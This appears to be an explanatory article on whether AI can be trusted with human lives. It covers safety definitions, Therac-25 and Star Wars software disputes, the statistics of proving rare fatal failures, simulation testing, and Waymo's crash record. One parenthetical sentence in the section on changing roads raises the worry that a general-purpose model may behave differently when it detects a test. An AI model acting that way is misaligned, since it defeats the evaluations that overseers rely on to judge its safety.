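# Whether AI systems can be trusted with human lives

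## What it means to trust a machine with lives

Whether to trust artificial intelligence with human lives has become a practical question in engineering, medicine, law and the ethics of war, because companies and governments now use it where a mistake can kill. Driverless cars carry passengers, programs read medical scans, a state pilot scheme lets software renew prescriptions, and armed forces want AI in weapons. The people who build, regulate and use these systems, and the people injured by them, disagree about how much the systems should be allowed to do and what kind of evidence would settle the question.

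Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can directly cause death or serious injury. Flight controls, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems all qualify. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee's study from the US National Academies, takes a slightly broader view and adapts its definitions from an international standard. It defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare reactor meltdown can be compared with an everyday car crash. Tolerable risk is the level a society accepts in a given setting, and a system is safe when its risk is below that level. Safety in this sense is never absolute, and it depends on the setting. An aircraft's tolerable risk, for example, is different in airline service than in war.

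A hazard is the stage before harm. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, equates it with an "unsafe state" of the system. A car heading for someone on a crossing without slowing down is in such a state, whether or not it hits her.

### Programmed and learned behaviour

The pedestrian detector in a driverless car receives camera images and marks where the people are. A programmer could write it as a list of rules, one of which might count an upright shape between one and two metres tall, moving at walking pace, as a pedestrian. Such a program would work badly, but an inspector could read it, notice that it leaves out a woman in a wheelchair and a man lying in the road, and have the programmer add rules for them.

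Nobody writes those rules for a learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data. As the National Academies describe the process, each training image carries a label such as "pedestrian". An algorithm adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on those images (missed people, misclassified objects and wrong positions). The engineers stop when they are satisfied, and those numbers are the detector. It contains no written rule about wheelchairs for an inspector to check. If the training images included few wheelchairs, the detector may miss them on the road, and the practical way to find out is to test it on some.

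A pedestrian detector that scores perfectly on its training images may still fail on the images it receives once the car is in service. It is least reliable when those images differ from the training images, a difference known as distribution shift, and existing methods have trouble telling whether a new image differs in this way. Safety engineers have many techniques for checking that software meets its specification, but these are of little use here because nobody has written a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

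### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a driverless car relies on its detector. She has let an outcome depend on it, perhaps without thinking about it, and that can be wise or foolish. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the car, and of the company that runs it, that justify relying on them. People often rely on machines that aren't trustworthy and don't use ones that are. In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean reliance alone, a belief that the reliance is deserved, or something that holds only between people.

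In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), a short essay for the United Nations University, Joanna Bryson treats the personal sense of trust as the proper one and concludes that no one should trust AI. She describes trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. AI, she argues, is a set of techniques for developing software. Its only possible peers are other such techniques, which do not trust anything, so people cannot trust AI even if they feel that they do.

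Bryson's second argument, which carries more practical weight, is that nobody should need to trust an AI system because engineers can build it for accountability. People can know how likely it is to perform its task, and when it causes damage they can hold the humans behind it to account. She argues that this is possible even for complex systems that learn. Societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, though the people inside them also learn, act on their own and have brains far harder to inspect than any machine. Records of who did what, and why, make that possible, so she wants software firms to log their code, data and tests, and to monitor their systems after release. Any firm that cannot prove its diligence should be liable. She opposes treating the machine itself as the responsible party. An AI system with legal personality would be "the ultimate shell company"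 for people who want to escape blame, and the law could not deter it, because legal deterrence works through the human fear of losing money, liberty or standing.

A natural reply to Bryson is that engineers use "trust" in a different sense. When the National Academies write that a learned model "cannot be trusted" on inputs its training data did not cover, they mean that people would have no good grounds for relying on it there. If trust is justified reliance, it does not have to be between peers, and whether to trust a machine with lives depends on whether people have good grounds for relying on it. Bryson already allows for this, since knowing how likely a system is to do its task is very close to having grounds to rely on it.

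That settles the disagreement over the word but leaves two harder questions open. The first is whether anyone can know how likely a learned system is to fail when the failures that matter are rare. The second is how much accountability can do. A passenger deciding whether to get into the car learns little from the fact that her family could sue. A defender of Bryson would answer that the prospect of a lawsuit changes what the company builds long before the passenger arrives. That is a claim about how firms behave, so defining trust doesn't settle it.

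### Degrees of delegation

How much people rely on the detector depends on the job its makers give it. It may only warn the driver, who then decides what to do. It may steer and brake while a person watches. Or it may act unsupervised, which is full delegation because no person makes or checks the decision before it takes effect. Medicine has the same range. A program can mark a suspicious shadow for the radiologist, or clear a scan without a radiologist ever opening it.

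SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a body of automotive and aerospace engineers, sets out six levels of automation for cars. The levels concern what the standard calls the dynamic driving task. ANSI (2018), a guide from the American National Standards Institute, explains that this task covers everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, but not strategic choices such as where to go.

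| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Drives |
| 1 | Steering or speed, but not both | Drives, with that help |
| 2 | Steering and speed together, in some conditions | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
| 3 | All the driving, in some conditions | May disengage, but must take over on request |
| 4 | All the driving, inside predefined limits | Nothing, inside those limits |
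| 5 | All the driving, in all conditions | Nothing |

The big change for safety comes between Levels 3 and 4, when the system stops relying on a person as the fallback. People disagree about whether a human is a good fallback at the lower levels.

SAE International defines the levels by the role that the design expects of the human and of the system, whatever either does in practice. A driver who ignores the road while using a Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels on a single trip. The levels don't grade quality, and the standard imposes no requirements, so a Level 4 car can be dangerous. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it steps in only for a moment, without changing the driver's role. The same pedestrian detector could therefore be used in both an emergency brake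 and a Level 4 taxi. If it misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver is still in charge of the car with the emergency brake, but there may be nobody in charge of the taxi.

The limits on a Level 4 vehicle are called its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to operate. The National Academies give daytime driving on dry freeways as an example. The makers have to show only that the car drives safely within its domain and can detect when it is about to leave. But a list of conditions can't cover everything the car might encounter within them. A dry freeway at noon can still have a mattress lying on it, or a kind of vehicle that appeared in no training image.

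### Two disputes from the 1980s

All of this predates machine learning. The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company. Eleven were installed in American and Canadian clinics. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government files.

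The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired the beam, at roughly a hundred times the current, into a target that produced X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The danger was that the high-current beam could fire with the wrong equipment in place. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. On the Therac-25, the company relied on software for much of that protection.

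On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, corrected the letter and started the treatment. She was practised and typed so quickly that the program could leave its data-entry phase before she had finished her changes. The console showed "Malfunction 54" and an apparent underdose. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads but received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000, according to later simulations. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same fault overdosed a second man, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator to reproduce the fault, and they succeeded after practising until they could type fast enough to trigger it.

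Many people had relied on the machine without good grounds. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the reasoning that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of "computer selects wrong energy" at one in a hundred billion without justifying the figure. The operator testified that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a burn, the company replied that its machine could not have caused it.

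The Therac-20 turned out to contain the same software error, but there it blew fuses rather than overdosing patients. Leveson concludes that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because safety is a property of the whole system in which it runs. She also separates safety from reliability. In her account, nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, so a program can do exactly what its designers asked and still kill someone. Bryson points out that after each death involving a driverless car, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived, which requires good records. At the first Therac-25 overdose, in Georgia, the machine's printout feature was switched off, and no paper copy of the treatment data existed.

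The other dispute concerned software that nobody had yet built. In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon nicknamed "Star Wars". David Parnas, a computer scientist with more than eight years' work on software for military aircraft, joined its panel on battle-management computing and resigned on 28 June 1985. He did not object to defence research as such. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the eight short essays in which he explained his resignation.

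Parnas starts from a difference between software and older engineering. In a bridge or an amplifier, a small change in the load makes a small change in the response, so an engineer who has tested two points knows a good deal about the points between. Software has an enormous number of separate states and lacks this continuity, so a test of one state may reveal nothing about the next. Programmers cope by trial and error. They release a program when the rate of new errors has fallen to a level managers will accept, and they keep repairing it in use. Parnas recalls helicopters ferrying programmers out to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

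That approach would not have been possible for missile defence. The software would have to identify warheads and decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day. It would run to hard deadlines, under a load nobody could predict, on a network that the enemy was attacking. It would also be larger than any system yet attempted, and different teams would keep changing its parts. No one could test it under realistic conditions before the war it was for, and the war would be over too soon for anyone to repair it. Mathematical proof would not help, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy one for this system. Parnas did not expect AI to help either. He found the term used in two senses. In the broad sense, it covered any program that solves problems that used to need human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of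 that kind, but no techniques unique to the field and nothing that would solve the missile-defence problem. In the narrow sense, it meant programs built from experts' rules of thumb, which he called dangerous because their behaviour is usually poorly understood and hard to predict. Safety engineers now make a similar complaint about learned systems, although these work quite differently.

That December, Parnas told a congressional committee that the country could have no confidence in such software (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). In a later interview, he said he had resigned because it was impossible to build "a system that we could trust" (Parnas, 1987, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*). Trust here means justified reliance, and Parnas claims that there could never be grounds for relying on such a system.

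Not everyone who knew the field agreed with Parnas. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* (1985) quoted another member, Charles Seitz of Caltech, who was not convinced either way about whether the system was feasible. Others thought Parnas had judged the concept too early, while it was still in development. The Eastport Study Group (1986), which advised the missile-defence office on the computing problem, took a more favourable view of the software. Parnas's argument is also limited to systems that must work the first time, against an opponent, without a full test beforehand. A driverless-car company can test on real streets and fix what goes wrong, but it needs a lot of driving to learn anything about rare deaths. Weapons that face an enemy who adapts are closer to the case Parnas had in mind.

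### Who disputes what

Safety engineers want someone to identify the hazards and argue, before a system is used, that each is under control, while developers of learned systems more often point to measured performance and to the record of the human drivers or doctors the system would replace. The National Academies found little interaction between the two groups, and thought machine-learning researchers were too ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks. Professional bodies, such as doctors' organizations, debate whether their members may act on a result that nobody can explain, and who is to blame if they do.

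Victims' groups ask who is responsible for a death, and a lower death toll does not settle that question. One reason, given by Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Safety Paradox*, a review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, is that the people who benefit from a system may not be the people it harms. Armed forces disagree with campaigners, and sometimes with their own lawyers, about whether a machine may select a human target. Regulators have to decide before these questions are settled, and they are criticized for how they do it. Coldicutt and colleagues warn that pressure to deploy quickly can push assurance aside. Leveson criticizes the US Food and Drug Administration for putting more effort into the reporting of radiation accidents than into preventing them.

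## What testing can prove about rare fatal failures

Between 2009 and 2015, Google's driverless cars covered about 1.3 million miles, with trained operators ready to take the wheel. They had eleven crashes, and nobody died. This record provides almost no evidence about how often the cars would kill people. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US policy research institute RAND, puts the rate for human drivers in the US at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have had a 98.6% chance of covering the same distance without killing anyone, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would have had an 87% chance.

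### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small chance, λ, of a fatal failure in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. It gets through one mile safely with probability 1 − λ and through n miles with probability (1 − λ)^n, which for a small λ is very close to e^(−λn). Now suppose it has driven n miles without a death, and its makers claim that its rate is below λ. If they are wrong, the chance of such a clean record was at most e^(−λn). Statisticians accept the claim with confidence C once that chance has fallen to 1 − C, so the distance needed is

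n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

To claim a given rate of deaths per mile with 95% confidence, the makers need to log −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by that rate in miles without a death. To show that a car kills no more often than human drivers, they need about 275 million such miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Ten thousand cars would take about six and a half weeks.

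The same rule applies to hours. The civil aviation target for the most critical equipment is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Dividing three by that rate gives three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The target isn't excessive, because *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that a thousand aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

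Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in this calculation means a car with a worse rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean that this car has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before anyone drove it.

Even a car 20% safer than human drivers has only a 9% chance of passing the test by driving 275 million miles without a death. If one person dies during the test, the makers need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

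Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock consider a car whose true fatality rate is 20% below the human rate. Over about five billion miles, human drivers would kill around 54 people and the car around 43. That gap of eleven deaths is only just large enough to distinguish from chance variation, and a test of that length has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising the chance to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the hundred cars. If the car is only 5% better, the distance is 215 billion miles.

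These are minimum figures because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the fall since then came from better-designed vehicles. A company that spends years collecting miles may therefore end up beating an outdated benchmark.

### Two results from 1993

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before developers of driverless cars did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a flight-control program with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program fails on average once in ten billion hours. Engineers running ten copies continuously would expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. With ten thousand copies, they would expect to wait about 114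 years.

Butler and Finelli then examined the shortcuts that engineers had proposed. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows. The faults that cause the most failures appear first, so each later fault tends to be less dangerous and to take longer to find. In data from some large computer systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

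Another shortcut was to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Engineers also can't establish independence by testing a very reliable system. If joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely reveal none, and the engineers will wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

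Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction and asked what a clean past implies about the future. Suppose a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its failure rate. One way to represent that ignorance is to treat every rate as equally plausible at the start. The clean record then makes high rates less plausible, and averaging over the rates that remain gives the probability of surviving a further time t:

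t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore gives an even chance of surviving another thousand hours, and a 95% chance of surviving only about 53. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require first observing a billion hours without failure.

An observer who starts with an opinion about the system can reach a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion then depends mostly on the opinion. In one of their examples, the goal is to show that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, but the test can run for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, the observer has to more or less believe it before the test begins.

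Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence, and how much testing someone is willing to pay for. It would differ, for example, between a nuclear protection program of a few lines and an air-traffic network. They deny that their 1993 argument set a fixed limit, such as one failure in ten thousand or a hundred thousand demands, though readers often took it that way. They also found that reliability requirements had grown faster than the means of checking them. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system a hundred times more reliable than the one its predecessor had needed twenty years before.

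### Changing roads and changing software

No car has the same chance of killing someone in every mile. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give the example of a camera-based detector, which is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. An average rate is still useful if the mix of easy and hard miles stays the same, and Zhao and colleagues regard the simple model as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. But suppose a car is twenty times as dangerous in heavy rain, and that it met heavy rain on 2% of its test miles. In a city where the figure is 20%, its average fatality rate would be about three and a half times as high, though nobody had touched the software. (General-purpose models raise the further worry that a system may behave differently when it detects a test.)

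Herd and colleagues respond by keeping a separate record for each kind of situation. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night make eight situations, and evidence counts only towards those in which it probably arose. Testing this on an object detector trained on driving images exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden. But the method adds no evidence. It divides the same miles among eight records, and the one for windy, rainy nights will fill slowly.

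Software updates cause a larger problem, because the n in the formula counts miles driven by a single version of the software. If a company updates its cars every four weeks, a hundred cars driving day and night cover about 1.7 million miles between updates, or 0.6% of the 275 million they need. The company would need about 16,400 cars to finish the test before the next update, and it would have to repeat the test for every new version.

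Restarting the mile count from zero after every update seems too harsh, since many updates change little and the company usually makes them to remove faults it has found. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper limit on the damage a bad repair can do. They think the only way to become confident that a repair has added no new fault is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing one. Retraining a neural network also leaves no changed lines of code for an engineer to read, so it is harder to tell what the old miles still show about the new version.

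Zhao and colleagues consider an argument for still counting miles driven before the software was retrained. Many driverless cars have a simple safety system, separate from the learned software, that can stop the car. If that system prevents most deaths and stays the same, the overall death rate may stay roughly constant while the learned software changes. They accept this only as a first approximation, because retrained software will make different mistakes, and the safety system may be worse at catching them. An earlier study found that accident rates stayed roughly constant over time, but they don't think this finding is enough to justify the assumption.

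An assessor can also give the old record partial weight. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) analyzes a car that moves to new conditions, where adverse scenarios make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. The assessor already has fairly high confidence in the car and expects the new conditions to be no harder. After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, the assessor is 84.4% confident that the car fails less than once in a thousand scenarios. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises this only to about 89.9%, and more of them would add very little, because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how much the old record can raise confidence. A failure rate of one in a thousand scenarios is also a modest target compared with one death in about 92 million miles.

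### Starting with some confidence

Before a car goes on the road, engineers already have some evidence of how safe it is from design reviews, brake tests and simulations. The three-over-rate rule doesn't use that evidence, but Bayesian inference does. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates based on that evidence, and updates it as the car drives more miles.

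With very few deaths to learn from, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who has to draw a complete curve will put more into it than anyone knows. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask only for a partial belief: that the car meets some ambitious goal ε with probability θ. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, searches all the priors that fit this belief for the one that gives the lowest final confidence. For a clean record, the worst case puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p, the rate that the makers want to rule out. After n clean miles, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is at least

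θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

If an assessor is 90% sure before road testing that a car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough for 95% confidence that the car's rate is no higher than the human rate. If the assessor is only 50% sure, the car needs 273 million such miles, almost as many as without any prior confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that this method can reduce testing to a feasible amount if confidence is already fairly high.

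One death greatly increases the number of miles needed. Zhao and colleagues also set a floor below which no car's rate of fatal failures can fall, because a tyre can always burst, and suggest one fatal failure in a million billion miles as an example. After a death, the worst-case prior moves the safe possibility down to that floor, where a death would be almost inconceivable. The assessor who began 90% sure now needs about 1.6 billion miles, more than three times what the ordinary calculation requires after one death. A less pessimistic prior would give a smaller number, but choosing one after the death would defeat the purpose of the method.

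Justifying the 90% is harder. According to Zhao and colleagues, one source is the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that turned out to be free of safety faults over long use. Littlewood and Strigini had already worked out how many past successes this takes. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, a company would need eight earlier driving systems, all built in the same way and shown to be a hundred times safer than people, and no company is close to that. A simple emergency-stop system resembles more systems with long records, and engineers can verify it by conventional means, so the strongest prior evidence may be for that system rather than the one that normally drives the car.

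The basic method also treats each mile as an independent test, which is doubtful when a fleet drives the same streets every day with the same software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to cases where one outcome may affect the chance of the next.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so a company can measure them much sooner. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that crashes might be the better measure. Seat belts and air bags keep most crashes from killing anyone, and they will still be there when the driver has gone. Kalra and Paddock had worked out the distances, all at 95% confidence:

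| What the makers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

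A large fleet can drive 65 million miles. Thomas (2016) added that the comparison with human drivers holds only if the driverless cars face the same range and frequency of conditions, so millions of miles on wide, dry streets in the afternoon would not be enough.

The figures for human drivers also have gaps. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. A company that logs every scrape and compares its total with police reports will make its cars look worse than they are.

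The deeper difficulty is inferring a death rate from a crash rate. American drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, but a driverless car may not have the same ratio. Suppose it has half as many crashes because it never rear-ends anyone in a queue, but it sometimes fails to see a pedestrian at speed, so its crashes are three times as likely to kill. It would then kill 50% more people than human drivers despite its excellent crash record. Only data on deaths could establish the car's own ratio, and nobody has those data yet. Serious injuries are a better proxy than minor crashes because they share more causes with deaths, but they are also rarer. Near misses are more common than crashes, but they are a less direct guide to deaths.

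Another proxy is the rate of disengagements, in which a human operator takes over from the software. Companies have seen this rate fall. Zhao and colleagues think the trend is useful for planning a test programme but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

### Simulated miles

A simulator can produce miles faster than any fleet. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion simulated miles and about 20 million real ones. Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so researchers concentrate on the dangerous moments. If a lorry swerves into a car's path once in a million miles, a simulator can stage the swerve in every run. Researchers can then divide the share of runs that end in a crash by a million to estimate how often such swerves cause crashes per mile. In a 2023 paper in Nature, Feng and colleagues trained the simulated drivers around the car to create such moments, and reported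 that this sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At the lower end, a test that needed 275 million miles would need 275,000.

Butler and Finelli were sceptical of accelerated testing. They calculated that even a slow system, taking one input a minute and tested a thousand times faster than it would run in service, would need 42 years of testing to find the last bug that mattered. They added that someone must also check whether the program's answer was right, which makes each test take longer. Computers have since improved so much that Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now test very extensively in simulation. Their main doubt is whether the simulator accurately represents real use and whether a program can correctly mark each result as safe or unsafe.

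Both doubts are greater when the driver is a learned system. A real car's cameras pick up glare, dirt and odd reflections. If the simulator draws these slightly wrong, it tests the detector on images the detector will never receive on the road. The speed-up also depends on knowing how often the lorry swerves in real traffic. If the test assumes once in a million miles and the true figure is once in a hundred thousand, the estimated death rate will be ten times too low, however many times the simulator runs the scene. The simulator can speed up testing only for dangers that somebody has put into it or that its simulated drivers can produce. If nobody has included a mattress falling onto the freeway and no simulated driver can drop one, the car is never tested against it.

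### Releasing a few cars at a time

If neither test driving nor simulation can show before release whether the cars are safe enough, some of the evidence has to come from use. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies, with regulations that change as results arrive. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a more formal version by Bishop and colleagues. The company releases only a few cars at first, so few people face the risk while the uncertainty is greatest. It calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance that the cars will run without failure for a limited period, and adds more as they accumulate miles without failure.

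The early stages still need a prior. Without one, 19 million clean miles give only a 95% chance that the next million will pass without a death, while average human drivers would manage that about 99% of the time. A company that waits until its cars do well on this calculation may never release them. If it releases them sooner, it gathers the evidence by exposing people to the risk, some of whom did not agree to take part. Littlewood and Strigini allow that society might accept a weaker requirement for some systems early in their working lives. They want this to be an open social and political decision about acceptable risk, not one justified by overstating what the tests prove.

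## What the crash record of driverless cars shows

Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has expanded gradually since. Its cars operate at Level 4, with nobody in the driver's seat. They covered 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, when they also drove 13.5 million miles in San Francisco and 5 million in Los Angeles. No other company has published a comparable record.

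In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared that record with human driving in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, and they have submitted the paper to a journal. By their count, crashes that a person would have reported to the police happened 1.28 times per million miles with Waymo's driverless cars and 4.06 times with human drivers, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

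### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

The hard part of the study was counting the same kinds of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Until June 2025 the requirement covered almost any physical contact. In one reported case, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers don't call the police about scrapes like that, and they don't report many of their real crashes either.

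Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records. Companies had often filed several reports on one crash, and removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then cut the list to 736 by dropping incidents on private property, those in which a person had been driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car.

The three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no costly sensors or company name on its doors. They always counted a crash in which an airbag went off, but generally not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups. Of those 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo's cars,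 and in 64 of these the car had no human driver.

The data on human drivers combine police-reported crashes in Arizona, California and Texas with federal mileage estimates totaling about 222 billion miles. They exclude freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to count. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than human drivers had, while counting only the 25 that the researchers felt sure about would give 0.5, or 88% fewer. Waymo would be no better than human drivers only if the researchers were wrong to exclude 139 of the 308 incidents they left out, almost half.

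Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal reports. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of those they had dismissed. They conclude that they had, if anything, counted too many crashes. That is doubtful, because they dismissed so many incidents that 16% is about 92. Police were involved in about 180 incidents across the three groups, more than the 159 the researchers counted. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, police were involved in about 83 of their incidents, which would put Waymo's rate 59% below the human one, a somewhat smaller advantage than in the original count. Police may also attend a minor bump involving a robotaxi when they would ignore the same bump between two ordinary cars.

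### How much 64 crashes can establish

Chance would make the number of crashes vary from one stretch of 50 million miles to the next. If crashes happen independently, a count of N typically varies by about √N. For 64 crashes, that is 8, or one-eighth of the count. To get a 95% range for the rate, statisticians multiply and divide it by about e^(1.96/√N), which here is 1.28. Waymo's rate was about 0.315 times the human one, so the range runs from 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the interval in the study. Chance could therefore explain the difference between a 60% reduction and a 75% one, but not the whole reduction.

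The figures for single cities are less certain. The last column of the table uses an exact form of the same calculation, which works better for small counts.

| City | Driverless miles | Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
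| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

Austin was the only city where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, but that result is almost meaningless because one fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate.

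The San Francisco comparison is harder to interpret because Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. If crashes are more frequent per mile on dense city streets, the human benchmark there is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than the comparison shows. The mix of cities makes little difference to the overall result. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives an expected 192 crashes, and Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer.

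These ranges cover only chance. They leave out any error in the researchers' judgements, and they are too narrow if crashes come in clusters.

The researchers thought the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended another car in only two of the two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, though the uncertainty range just includes no difference. Robotaxis might be expected to have more of these crashes if they brake oddly. The three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, and the one with a pedestrian are too few to support a conclusion.

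### Injuries, deaths and Waymo's own figures

Fourteen of the 64 crashes injured someone. At the human rate, about 74 crashes would have injured someone, so Waymo's injury rate was 81% lower (range 68% to 89%). Nobody recorded the severity of any injuries in another seven crashes. If all seven involved injuries, the rate would still be about 72% lower.

Waymo claims that over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

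Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark differently from IIHS. According to Teoh and colleagues, one of their methods adds an estimate of unreported human crashes to the police count. A federal estimate for 2019 suggests that a third of injury crashes go unreported, which would raise the human injury crash rate by half. The method assumes that unreported human crashes resemble the minor incidents that robotaxi companies have to report. Another method avoids this assumption by using only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those with serious injuries or an airbag deployment, but this leaves far fewer crashes to compare.

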